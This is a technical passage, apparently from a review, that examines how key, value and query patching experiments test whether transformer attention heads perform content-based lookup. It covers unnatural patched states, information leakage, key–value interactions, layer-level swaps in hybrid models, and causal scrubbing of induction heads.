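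The fourth measure is how often the most-attended entry switches to the predicted one. Gandikota and colleagues measured this in 100 heads that earlier work had identified and that they did not patch directly. After the key patch, these heads attended mainly to the predicted panel in 82.3% of cases, close to the 83.1% in which the model gave the predicted letter. This agreement suggests that the edit changed the answer by changing where later heads attended. Because a switch counts the same whether the original entry's share of attention falls from 51% to 49% or from 97% to 2%, the attention weights are also worth reporting.

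### States that the model never produces

A patched model can give the predicted answer because the edit has put it in a state that never normally occurs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with points in a circle. Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural vectors on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 41% longer than any natural vector. If these were key vectors, a query pointing in the same direction as the mixed key would give it a score about 41% higher than any natural key's. The head might then attend to the mixed key because of its length rather than because it matched.

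Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states when they repeated the method of Feng and Steinhardt, who exchanged binding labels by adding average differences between activations. They stress that this doesn't make the original conclusions wrong. Some unnatural states are harmless because no later computation depends on the affected directions. Others activate routes that the model does not normally use.

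Makelov and colleagues give a small example of such a route. A network turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number never affects the output, and the second is always zero, so the network copies *x* through the third. If the recipient has *x* = 1 and the donor has *x* = 5, patching only the direction in which the first two numbers increase equally changes the recipient's hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the donor's output, even though the patch did not change the third number, the only one that normally carries *x* to the output.

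They found something similar in GPT-2 small. Training a single direction in one MLP layer to change the predicted name produced the 46.7% decrease mentioned above, while patching the layer's entire activation gave −8%, a slight change the wrong way. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the decrease fell to 13.5%.

This problem mostly concerns edits to part of a vector, especially a part trained to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. In one example, a trained direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B's final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. They recommend comparing every learned edit with a patch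 of the whole state at the same place. For a head, the equivalent is to replace the full key vector with one from a natural donor.

Measuring how unusual the edited state looks is a less reliable check. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags activations that are far from the natural average, relative to how much natural activations vary. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this kind of measure by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on normal prompts, so Liu and Chen knew which successful patches depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying those patches in all four models, because they tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. The measure that *reward-lens* uses did better in some tests but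 was inconsistent.

The results were more encouraging for full patches from natural donors. In the unmodified models, 0.0% of the successful patches relied on MLP neurons firing outside their normal range. But Liu and Chen checked only MLP neurons at the last position, so they could have missed an unusual route through attention or an unusual combination of normal neuron values. They also replaced whole residual states, whereas a key-only patch combines the donor's keys with the recipient's values, which may never occur together in an ordinary run.

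Controls can test whether the edit works only because it disturbs the head. One control adds a random vector to the key, with the same length as the real change. If that also redirects attention to the predicted entry, the result doesn't support matching. This control is easy to pass, however. In a head with 64 components, a random vector typically has only about an eighth of its length in the direction of the query, so it barely changes the score. A stricter control swaps the keys for "pear" and "cherry" while the query is still "mango". This is a natural edit of the same kind in the same head, but a lookup would still return "wood".

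### Information that has already moved

A key swap also assumes that the information is still only in the swapped entry. By the time the head acts, later tokens may have copied it, and the model could answer from those copies. *KVEraser* (2026), which tries to make a model forget part of its prompt, is motivated by this problem. Deleting a passage's stored keys and values does not change those of later tokens, which were computed while the passage was still visible.

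The copies can be enough to affect behaviour. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) gave a model a name followed by a passage, stored the keys and values for the passage alone, and reused them in a new prompt. The model produced the missing name in 35 of 100 cases. *MEMENTO* (2026) studies models that summarise their reasoning and then discard it. It hid a passcode in a block of reasoning and tried to read the passcode's digits from a later summary that could not attend to the block. It recovered the digits with 26.7% accuracy in Qwen3-8B and 23.0% in Qwen3-32B, where chance was 10%. Some information therefore survived, but this test does not show that the models used it.

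In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of leaked information from the effect of moving tokens. They gave three models a list of facts followed by updates, hid the outdated facts, and asked about the earlier situation. Recomputing the later states with the outdated facts hidden reduced accuracy by about 20 to 41 percentage points, even though every token kept its original position. Moving the existing states to close the gaps, and correcting their rotations, changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The models had therefore been using information about the outdated facts that the later states retained.

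In key swaps, leakage can cause a false negative. If the final position already contains "wood", moving the head's attention to "glass" may not change the answer. Gandikota and colleagues saw this when they blocked the 32 letter-fetching heads from attending to the image. The model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because text tokens between the shape's name and the end of the prompt had also picked up the letter. When they blocked those tokens too, only 2.6% of the answers remained correct. They also ran the opposite test, letting only the 32 heads at the last position and the token naming the shape attend to the image. The model answered correctly in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the 32.

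The donor's activations can also carry information that the edit isn't meant to transfer. When Gandikota and colleagues patched queries to transfer the requested shape, the model answered from the donor's location in 8.1% of cases. Some of the queries came from layers where the model had already started computing which panel matched, so they carried the location as well as the request. Choosing heads that transferred the request but not the location eliminated these errors, but required 128 heads instead of eight.

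Edits at other positions help to locate such copies. An experimenter can apply the same kind of patch at the comma after an entry, at a later entry, or at the last position, and see whether that also changes the answer. If it does, the information has spread, and the head's read from the original entry is not the only route. Edits to unrelated material show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the prompt at all. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, models read stories about people moving objects. Hiding every movement except each person's latest reduced the number of correct answers about where objects had been by 17 to 25 out of 100. Hiding the same number of tokens of unrelated text changed the number by at most three.

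### When the effect of a key depends on the values

Even with a clean edit and no leakage, a key patch has no single effect size, because its effect depends on the values. If an edit changes one position's weight from α to α′ and its value from *v* to *v*′, that position's contribution to the head's output changes by

$$\alpha'v'-\alpha v=(\alpha'-\alpha)v+\alpha(v'-v)+(\alpha'-\alpha)(v'-v)$$

The first term is the effect of the key edit alone, the second is the effect of the value edit alone, and the third is an interaction that appears only when both change. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure interactions between a component and the rest of the model with four runs. The same calculation works for the keys and values of one head. If *Y(K, V)* is the logit difference with the original keys and values, and a prime marks the edited ones,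 then

$$\text{interaction}=Y(K',V')-Y(K',V)-Y(K,V')+Y(K,V)$$

In the mango example, the head's contribution to "wood" minus "glass" is:

| Keys | Values | Entry read | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1 | 0.947*c* |
| Swapped | Original | 2 | −0.947*c* |
| Original | Swapped | 1 | −0.947*c* |
| Swapped | Swapped | 2 | 0.947*c* |

The key swap reduces the head's contribution by 1.89*c* when the values are in their original order and raises it by the same amount when the values are swapped. The interaction between the two swaps is 3.79*c*, four times the head's original contribution. If their effects were additive, swapping both keys and values would give −2.84*c*, but in a lookup the two swaps cancel. We should therefore expect a large interaction from a head that performs lookup.

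Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CACHELINK*, ran all four combinations on a much larger scale. They translated Qwen3-14B's stored keys and values into approximate ones for Qwen3-32B, so that the larger model could continue without rereading the text. They then replaced the approximate keys, values, or both with the larger model's own. Correcting only the keys or only the values did not consistently help across five tasks, and they concluded that the effect of each depends on the other. Variation between tasks is fairly weak evidence for this, because some tasks might depend more on keys and others more on values. The experiment also replaced entire caches, so it can't identify an interaction in a particular head.

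*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) compares key swaps and value swaps in a model choosing a number when any choice is acceptable. An edit just before the answer changed the model's choice from 17 to 15 and changed the stored keys and values in the last six layers. Replacing only the values produced about 54% of the shift, and replacing only the keys produced about 14%. Some of the remaining effect, roughly 32%, may require both changes, but the percentages alone don't establish this.

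Interactions with the rest of the model are another reason to choose a donor that differs from the recipient as little as possible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that these interactions are limited by how far the activations move. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads twice, first by inserting activations from the edited run into the original run, then by doing the reverse. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but 0.509 on the task about Mary and John with a donor that used unrelated names. Running a patch in both directions shows whether the choice of recipient matters.

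A result from one head may also change when another head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time often gives little evidence about such interactions, and recommend changing both components together. They tested this on name-mover heads in GPT-2 small and the earlier heads that influence where the name-movers attend. With the name-mover's output held fixed, changing an earlier head altered the name-mover's effect on the answer by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

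## Swapping keys or values across whole layers

To edit one head, an experimenter must first find the right one. Swapping the keys or values of every head in a layer, or in many layers, avoids that search. Dinh and colleagues did this between prompts about different facts, and Zeng and colleagues edited blocks of layers in models given small dictionaries. In both studies the model's answer often changed to match the edit, but some of these results would occur in any transformer, whatever its heads were doing.

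### Exchanging keys and values between factual prompts

Dinh and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on prompts from CounterFact, a dataset introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Each record has a prompt, its true answer and a false alternative. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives the example "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", with "French" as the true answer and "English" as the alternative.

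They paired each factual prompt with counterfactual prompts that had the same number of tokens but called for a different answer. While a model read the factual prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the counterfactual prompt. With *f* for factual and *cf* for counterfactual, the key swap is

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_f K_{cf}^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_f$$

They lifted the swap after the first new token, and checked whether the first word of the output matched either answer.

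Swapping only the values produced the counterfactual answer in 50% of cases in OLMo 2 and 90% in Qwen2.5-14B, with the other models in between. Swapping both keys and values produced it in 100% of cases in all seven models. Swapping only the keys left factual accuracy at around 30% to 40% and did not produce the counterfactual answer.

The 100% was close to guaranteed. A transformer's next-token prediction depends only on the current token and the keys and values stored for the text before it. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes text generation in these terms, and *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states as a proposition that the stored keys and values are an exact internal state of the model. To see what this implies for the swap, let $h_l$ be the residual state at the last position after layer *l*. Then

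$$h_l = F_l(h_{l-1}, K_l, V_l)$$

where $F_l$ covers the layer's attention and its MLP. The donor's run obeys the same equation with the same keys and values. If both prompts end in the same token, such as "is", the two runs also start from the same $h_0$. They therefore compute the same query in the first layer, get the same $h_1$, compute the same query in the second layer, and so on up to the logits. The edited model has in effect read the donor prompt.

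This argument requires a swap in every layer, but Dinh and colleagues don't say which layers they swapped. Any unswapped layer would still have read the recipient's subject, so a perfect score in seven models suggests that they swapped every layer. The score also implies that every model answered every counterfactual prompt as expected before any edit, because a copy of the donor's run can't be more accurate than the run itself. That would be surprising unless they had filtered the prompts first, but they don't report accuracy on unedited prompts. If some prompt pairs ended in different tokens, the argument holds only approximately, because the first query would still come from the recipient.

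The joint swap is a baseline for the value swap. The two edits differ only in whose keys the model uses, so mismatched keys prevented the counterfactual answer in about 10% of cases in Qwen2.5-14B and 50% in OLMo 2. In the other cases, the recipient's keys were good enough for the model to give that answer. This result is compatible with lookup, but also with heads that read from a fixed position or take a fixed average.

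The donor's values also come from an undisturbed run of the donor prompt. By the late layers, the state at the last position may already contain the donor's answer. The value vector at that position could then carry the answer into the recipient without any head retrieving it.

### Why swapping only the keys broke retrieval

A key swap can redirect a head only if the prompt contains another entry for it to read, and these prompts have one subject and no stated answer. Suppose the donor prompt is about an English speaker and the recipient is about Danielle Darrieux, a French speaker. A head using the donor's keys to find the subject would attend to the position of the donor's subject. Darrieux's name is probably at or near that position in the recipient, and the value vectors there still carry information about her. The head would return information about a French speaker, or nothing useful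 if it attended to the wrong word. None of the recipient's values would lead to the answer "English", so the absence of counterfactual answers is what we'd expect whether or not the heads perform lookup.

The loss of factual accuracy has several possible causes. The subject may cover different tokens in the two prompts, so the donor's keys may make heads attend to the wrong word. The swap also affects heads at earlier positions, including those that combine "Danielle" with "Darrieux". In an ordinary implementation, each layer then computes its values from states that the wrong keys have already disturbed, so errors accumulate. A value swap avoids this accumulation because it inserts the donor's values unchanged at every layer, which may be why it did less damage.

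Dinh and colleagues interpret the effect of the key swap as forgetting, meaning that retrieval fails rather than being redirected. Without the accuracy before the swap, it's unclear how far performance fell.

A more basic problem is that the model has to supply "French" from its weights, and attention may not perform that step. Dinh and colleagues cite Geva and colleagues (2021), who found that MLP layers act as key-value memories, with keys in the weights that match recurring patterns in the text. If an MLP at "Darrieux" has already supplied "French", the attention heads only need to move it to the end of the prompt. Swapping the heads' values would then replace one retrieved fact with another, and swapping their keys would leave the stored association unchanged. A test of whether heads perform the lookup needs a prompt with arbitrary pairings such as "mango=wood", which the weights can't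 supply.

Dinh and colleagues left out a query swap because they considered it equivalent to swapping both keys and values. In a dictionary task, the two edits give different answers. For example, the recipient prompt might contain "mango=wood, pear=glass" and a question about "mango", while the donor prompt contains "mango=steel, pear=clay" and a question about "pear". With the donor's query, a lookup head in the recipient returns "glass". With the donor's keys and values, it returns "steel". The two edits are equivalent only if we also exchange the donor and recipient prompts, and even then the head adds its output to a different residual stream.

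### Replacing one record at one layer

Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, swapped keys, values or both in prompts that did contain the answer. Each prompt listed eight records, such as "Entity 06: B", and asked for the label of one entity. To make the donor prompt, they moved the entity names to other records and flipped all the labels. They made each swap at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for one record at a time, across all the layer's heads.

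The joint edit changed the logit difference between "A" and "B" by an average of 0.080 in absolute value. The interaction between the key edit and the value edit averaged 0.084. Adding the two separate effects therefore predicted the joint effect slightly less well than assuming no effect.

Lookup predicts a large interaction, but other mechanisms can produce one too. In a further run, Huang and colleagues measured an average interaction at the same layer of 0.116 on the retrieval task and 0.110 on a sentiment task, even though the sentiment prompt contained only eight labelled examples and no entry for the sentence being classified. The effects were also small, since a change of 0.08 logits changes the odds by only about 8%. Because the eight records shared two possible labels, a change in the answer would not identify which record the model had read.

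### Restoring a changed dictionary entry

Qwen3.5-9B, the main hybrid model that Zeng and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, arranged as eight blocks of three compressing layers, each followed by one ordinary attention layer. On the eight-entry dictionaries, retrieval first appears at layer 19, an ordinary attention layer that they call the reader.

They used "value swap" and "key swap" to mean restoration tests, unlike the swaps described so far. In the value swap, they changed "apple=red" to "apple=yellow" in the prompt, then replaced one block's output at the position of "yellow" with the output recorded for "red". The test succeeded if the model answered "red". In the key swap, they exchanged the key items of two entries, restored a block's original outputs at those positions, and checked whether the model returned to the original pairings.

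Restoring the first block's output succeeded in 98% of cases in both tests, while restoring any other block's output never succeeded. Restoring the input embeddings succeeded in 100% of cases, which is unsurprising because restoring them undoes the change to the prompt before the model processes it.

The 98% is more informative about the first block. Zeng and colleagues replaced only what the compressing layers had added, so the residual stream still contained the embedding of "yellow". Later layers must have relied mainly on the first block's version of the word. Replacing the whole block with a linear map, applied to each token separately, did not reduce retrieval accuracy, although it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text (perplexity rose from 10.6 to 44.7). For this task, the block seems to do little more than re-encode each word in a form that later layers can use.

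Neither restoration test isolates the reader's matching. Once the first block's output is restored, all later layers process something close to the original prompt and can rebuild the key vectors, the value vectors and any pointer to the right row. A model using position pointers could therefore pass the key swap as easily as one that matches content.

### Redirecting the reader

Another intervention, much closer to the reader, transplants a block's output at the last position between prompts that ask about different entries. Zeng and colleagues call the block just before the reader the Address block. Transplanting its output redirected the answer in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt format, while transplanting any other block's output did not. Copying the Address block's output at the dictionary positions had no effect.

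One of the three formats put the value first, as in "iron is the value of elder". The model reads from left to right, so the state at "iron" can't contain "elder", and a head can't find "iron" by matching "elder" there, as an induction head would. It could match at "elder" instead if an earlier layer had already copied "iron" there. The transplant still worked in 98% of cases, so the Address block's output doesn't depend on a single arrangement of keys and values.

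Zeng and colleagues ran the model with and without the block and recombined the results in the reader to find out whether the block shaped the query or the keys. They measured selectivity, which is the logarithm of the attention on the requested entry minus the average logarithm of the attention on the other entries.

| Query computed | Keys computed | Selectivity | Requested entry gets the most attention |
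|---|---|---|---|
| With the block | With the block | 5.45 | Not stated for this format |
| Without the block | With the block | 1.36 | About half of prompts |
| With the block | Without the block | 4.80 | All prompts |

At a selectivity of 5.45, the requested entry gets about 230 times as much attention as another entry typically does. This ratio falls to about 4 with the weakened query, but only to about 120 with the altered keys, so the Address block mainly builds the query. This comparison deletes information instead of exchanging it, so it doesn't establish that the reader would follow a key to a different entry.

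Cheng and colleagues found a role for the keys in Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model of the same family. In a sequence of the form "A B … C D … A", they replaced layer 18's output at the position of B with its output from a prompt that had a different word before B. This reduced the model's preference for B over D by 1.44 logits. Restoring only the original key vector at that position in layer 19 reversed 98.3% of the drop, while restoring the value or the query reversed almost none of it. The two studies may not conflict, because they used different tasks and models, and a key with misleading information can do more harm than one that is missing some information.

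Although removing the Address block left Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy at 1.00 in the main prompt format, it cut the model's preference for the right value over an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6 logits. Across the Qwen3.5 family, the effect of removal varied far more than the effect of a transplant:

| Model | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
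| 2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The 9B figures are averages over the three prompt formats, which is why the model's accuracy after removal is below 1.00. In the two largest models, no single block could redirect the answer, so Zeng and colleagues removed or transplanted several blocks together.

The block's output also works in a different model. Zeng and colleagues copied it from Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite4.0-1B, a separately trained hybrid with a different kind of compressing layer, after fitting a linear map between the two models' internal states. Granite then answered the question given to Qwen in 98% of cases. But both models were given the same dictionary, so the output could have encoded either "mango" or "the fourth entry".

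### From layers to heads

The same ambiguity affects all the transplants between prompts with the same dictionary. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, separated the two possibilities in other hybrid models. Their stories required two steps. For example, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, so the ball is in the garden. They copied the state at the last position of a donor story into another story, where Alice and the donor's row led to different places. When they did this at the input to Nemotron-H's last attention layer, Alice's place gained the most support of seven candidates in 39% of cases, against 14% by chance. The place in the donor's row also gained some support. The copied state therefore contained both the name and a weaker pointer to the row, and the state that Zeng and colleagues transplanted might have contained both too.

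A layer can also contain heads that work in different ways. Suppose one head matches content, another follows a row pointer, and both contribute equally to the answer. Transplanting a query that specifies both the name and the row would redirect both heads. Swapping two keys across the layer without changing the row pointers would redirect only the first head, so the two values would tie. Two heads that each gave equal weight to content and position could produce the same tie. Only editing the heads individually would distinguish these cases.

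Redirecting attention at one layer may not change the answer. Granite4.0-7B reads the dictionary at two attention layers. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted only the block before the first of these layers, that layer put 0.80 of its attention on the donor's entry, but the answer changed in only 3% to 6% of cases. The second layer was still using the recipient's query. Transplanting the blocks before both layers changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases.

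Retrieval in a hybrid can also happen outside the attention heads, so a change in its output can come from a lookup there. Kale and colleagues swapped two people's locations in the memory of the compressing layers that follow the last attention layer. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of the newly paired location over the original one by 2.7, though it usually didn't change the model's first choice. Four of the seven hybrids they tested showed this kind of effect. In two of these models, they made the person's name and the row point to different answers, and the models answered according to the name.

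Dinh and colleagues zeroed the keys of important words only in selected heads, one to four in most models. They used passages from books that the models could recite word for word. Zeroing the keys of up to 20 important words generally reduced recitation more than zeroing those of the same number of random words. But important words such as "dormouse" are probably more informative than random words, so the difference doesn't show that the heads were matching a query to them.

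Kale and colleagues came closer to individual heads by recording how a transplant changed the outputs of eight selected heads, then applying only those changes to an unedited run. This reproduced nearly all of the transplant's effect in Nemotron-H and 69% to 75% of it in Granite-H. Using the heads' outputs from the donor prompt instead removed most of the effect, so the heads were computing the answer from the recipient's facts. But the experiment changed the outputs of all eight heads together, so it does not show whether any one of them would read a different entry if an experimenter swapped two of its keys and kept its query and values fixed.

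## Key and value edits on induction heads

In a sequence such as "A B … C D … A", an induction head should attend to B and raise B's logit. It finds this position by matching the final A to the A that a previous-token head copied there. A key edit therefore changes the token before the value, or the information the previous-token head copied from it, and a value edit changes the token that the induction head copies. Swapping the keys gives "C B … A D … A", and a head that performs lookup should move its attention to D's new match and raise D's logit. Swapping the values gives "A D … C B … A", and the head should attend to the same position as before and output D.

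Neither rewrite isolates the information from one token, because the key and value vectors at B's position both come from a residual state that mixes B's embedding with information earlier heads copied from A. One way to avoid this is to compute the head's query, key and value from different texts, as researchers at Redwood Research did in 2022.

### How causal scrubbing works

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a hypothesis about how a network computes something. The hypothesis has to specify which parts of the network matter and what information each carries. The experimenter then makes every replacement of activations that the hypothesis allows and checks whether the network performs as well as before.

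For example, suppose a network judges whether either of two numbers is greater than 3, and the hypothesis is that one component checks the first number. If the first number is 5, the component's activation can come from any other input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as 8. The second number in that other input can be anything, because the component supposedly ignores it. The full procedure is:

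1. Pick an input and start at the network's output.
2. For each part feeding into it that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, substitute the activation from a random other input.
3. For each part that the hypothesis treats as important, pick another input that agrees on the relevant feature, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into that part.
4. On reaching the input tokens, run the resulting mixture and measure the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.
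5. Average over many inputs.

The replacements come from real inputs because zeros and averages can put the network in states it never normally reaches. An average also removes variation that later layers may depend on.

A key swap should produce a specific new answer, while a scrub should leave performance unchanged. Scrubbing can therefore show what information a head needs in its key, but not whether moving that key to another entry would move the head's attention there.

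### Scrubbing the query, key and value separately

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They used ordinary web text, but measured the loss only after tokens for which whatever followed an earlier occurrence in the text is often a better guess than the token's usual successor.

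The normal loss on these predictions was 0.160. When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text, it rose to 0.213. The researchers treated this gap of 0.053 as the heads' whole contribution and measured how much of it each hypothesis preserved:

$$\text{recovered}=\frac{0.213-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.053}$$

Their running example is the name "Dursley", which the model splits into " D", "urs" and "ley". After "Mrs. Durs", an induction head should read from an earlier "ley" and copy it. The textbook account makes three claims about how it does this:

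- The query at the second "urs" comes only from that token's embedding.
- The key at "ley" comes only from the previous-token head, and only from what that head carried from one position back.
- The value at "ley" comes only from the embedding of "ley".

To test the claim about the query, the researchers computed the query from the real embedding plus first-layer outputs from the unrelated text, while the keys and values still came from the real text. This recovered 51% of the gap. The equivalent tests recovered 79% for the key and 90% for the value. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

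The separate scrubs lost 49, 21 and 10 percentage points, 80 in total, while the joint scrub lost only 65. Some overlap is unsurprising in a lookup, because damaging the value has less effect when the head already reads from the wrong place.

### Four refinements, and a fifth

The researchers then allowed more information through. The table gives the percentage recovered at each stage.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
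|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Add the other first-layer heads, with typical attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Let queries and keys use three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Treat three of those heads as reading only the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

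Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads could have learned to use this altered representation instead of the raw embedding. The first refinement therefore included the outputs of all the first-layer heads, but took their attention weights from the unrelated text. The induction heads could then use a typical altered representation of the right token, but no information that depended on how attention varied with the context. This raised the joint figure from 35% to 62%.

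One test gave both queries and keys access to the current token and the two before it, to see whether the heads match longer stretches of text. In the Dursley example, " D" and "urs" both occur before the earlier "ley", so a head that compares both tokens has better evidence of a repeat than one that compares only "urs". With all three tokens available, the joint figure reached 76%.

Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Averaging their attention over unrelated texts hid this, because the copies are in different places in each text. When the researchers left these heads and the previous-token head unchanged, recovery reached 91%. But this hypothesis is less specific, because it lets the four heads pass on any information.

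First-layer heads take only embeddings as input, so attending to another copy of "Democratic" gives them the same content as attending to the current one. For the fourth refinement, the researchers therefore computed what the three heads would have output if they had attended only to the current token, and took the rest of their output from the unrelated text. With the previous-token head restricted again, this recovered 86%.

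Redwood Research gives 86% in its overview of the method and 89% in its introduction to the induction experiments. The higher figure comes from a refinement. The previous-token head does not always attend one position back. In "I've", for example, it skips a curly apostrophe and attends to "I". The researchers therefore sorted positions into typical and atypical ones, and took the head's attention pattern from a position of the same type.

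### Does a score of 35% count against lookup?

It is strong evidence against the textbook account of where the query and key come from. I don't think it is much evidence against lookup itself, though the scrubs don't fully settle that question.

Most of the shortfall was on the query side, and much of it came from how the model encodes a token, not from which tokens the head compares. Of the 49 points missing from the query, the first refinement recovered 25 while still using only the current token. Treating the three copy-reading heads properly recovered another 10, and letting the query use earlier tokens recovered only 11. These shares could change if the refinements were applied in a different order.

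The lookup description allows a key to represent more than one word. Earlier tokens make the key more complicated, but a head can still match a query about three tokens to a key about three tokens and return the paired value.

Others read the results more harshly. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that "induction heads are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". Shlegeris also admitted not knowing what such percentages mean, or whether an explanation that recovers half the loss is mostly right or basically wrong. *some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had worked at Redwood, describes the two-head circuit as probably the best short account of these heads, but leaves open whether the account is "mostly true but missing details" or covers only a small part of what they do.

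A high percentage needs caution too. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on small artificial computations whose workings are known. A false hypothesis could recover the full loss if the replacements helped on some inputs and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged. Scrubbing also couldn't distinguish two procedures that always give the same result, such as checking whether *x* > *y* or whether 1/*x* < 1/*y* for positive numbers. So the 86% supports the claim about which tokens the heads use, but another computation on the same tokens might score equally well.

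### Longer and looser matches

A lookup that compares several tokens can also give partial credit. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can weight each earlier context by how much of it matches the current one. In simplified form, if $m_j$ is the number of matching tokens before position *j* and *s* is what each match adds to the score, then

$$\text{weight}_j \propto e^{s\,m_j}$$

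When *s* is 2, a two-token match gets about 7.4 times the weight of a one-token match. A much larger *s* puts nearly all the attention on the longest match, while a small *s* makes the head blend the continuations of many partial matches.

Attention in larger models is consistent with this. In Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that keys after a two-token match received more than twice the attention of keys after a one-token match, and keys after a three-token match received even more. But classic one-token matching accounted for under 2% of attention on ordinary prose. Saanum (2025) found that when a token has had several successors, some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B favor the latest, some favor the earliest, and some depend on what came before the repeated token.

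Information about the wider context may reach the key through heads that look only one position back. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* describes one such head in a model reading sequences built from chunks nested inside larger chunks. The head's output also contained information about which second- and third-order chunks were present (a chunk's order is its level in the hierarchy). If earlier layers have passed information from token to token, a head that reads the previous position picks up some of it.

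Some matches don't involve repeated tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. They broke down its attention score and output into contributions from interpretable features. The query side represented an "ee" sound at the end of a line, and the key side represented a line break after such a sound. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. This breakdown covers only one example, and editing the rhyme feature would be a stronger test.

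Ablation gives some causal evidence from a larger model. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) prompted Gemma-2 9B with sums that were all off by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model learned to add one to the next answer. Ablating its previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition. The heads were therefore necessary for this induction-like behaviour, but ablating them removed retrieval rather than redirecting it.

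### Carrying, matching and copying

A restoration test can show more precisely where the information from the previous token is needed. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) uses a version that corrupts a key item and then restores the model's internal state at the value's position. If the model gives the right answer again, the information it needed was at that position. Cheng and colleagues restored only the key vector.

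They divide induction into three functions. *Carrying* brings information about A to B's position, *matching* uses the later A to select that position, and *copying* passes B on. To measure each one, they took the logit of B minus that of D in "A B … C D … A" and recorded how far a patch reduced it. The patches replaced what one layer added to the residual stream at one position, scaled to its original size:

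- For carrying, the donor had a different token before B, and the patch was at B's position.
- For matching, the donor was "C B … A D … A", and the patch was at the final A.
- For copying in a single head, the donor had new tokens in place of B and D. The patch changed only what the head read from the values, while its keys, query and attention weights stayed fixed.

The copying probe is a clean value edit. The matching probe is harder to interpret because the donor's activation at the final A may already contain D. The matching probe can locate the layer or head where the choice between B and D appears, but it can't show that the choice came from the head comparing content.

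In each of eight combinations of model, training run and attention layer, the same head had the largest matching effect and the largest copying effect. That head did not necessarily have the highest attention weight, so an experimenter who chose a head by attention weight could edit the wrong one.

In the restoration tests, Cheng and colleagues disrupted carrying just before an attention layer, then put the original key vector back at B's position. The recurrent hybrids in the table use compressing layers before their attention layers. The sliding-window hybrids instead use attention restricted to the last few tokens.

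| Model | Damage from disruption | Recovered by key | Recovered by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one local layer | 4.42 logits | 100.0% | 0.12 logits |
| Small model, three local layers | 6.49 logits | 98.2% | 0.17 logits |
| Recurrent hybrid, 79 million parameters | 2.71 logits | 98.9% | At most 0.06 logits |
| Recurrent hybrid, 318 million parameters | 2.22 logits | 83.1% | 0.00 logits |
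| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 logits | 98.3% | 0.03 logits |
| Sliding-window hybrid, window of 2 | 1.29 in loss | 100.2% | 0.00 in loss |
| Sliding-window hybrid, window of 8 | 1.33 in loss | 100.5% | 0.00 in loss |

The figure of 83.1% adds together the gains from restoring keys in two different attention layers, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

The value control tests whether the disruption at B's position damaged the value vector as well as the key. Restoring the value hardly helped, as lookup predicts, because the token to be copied was still B. Restoring a key at another position didn't help either, and in three of the models it reduced the preference for B by a further 1.1 to 1.3 logits.

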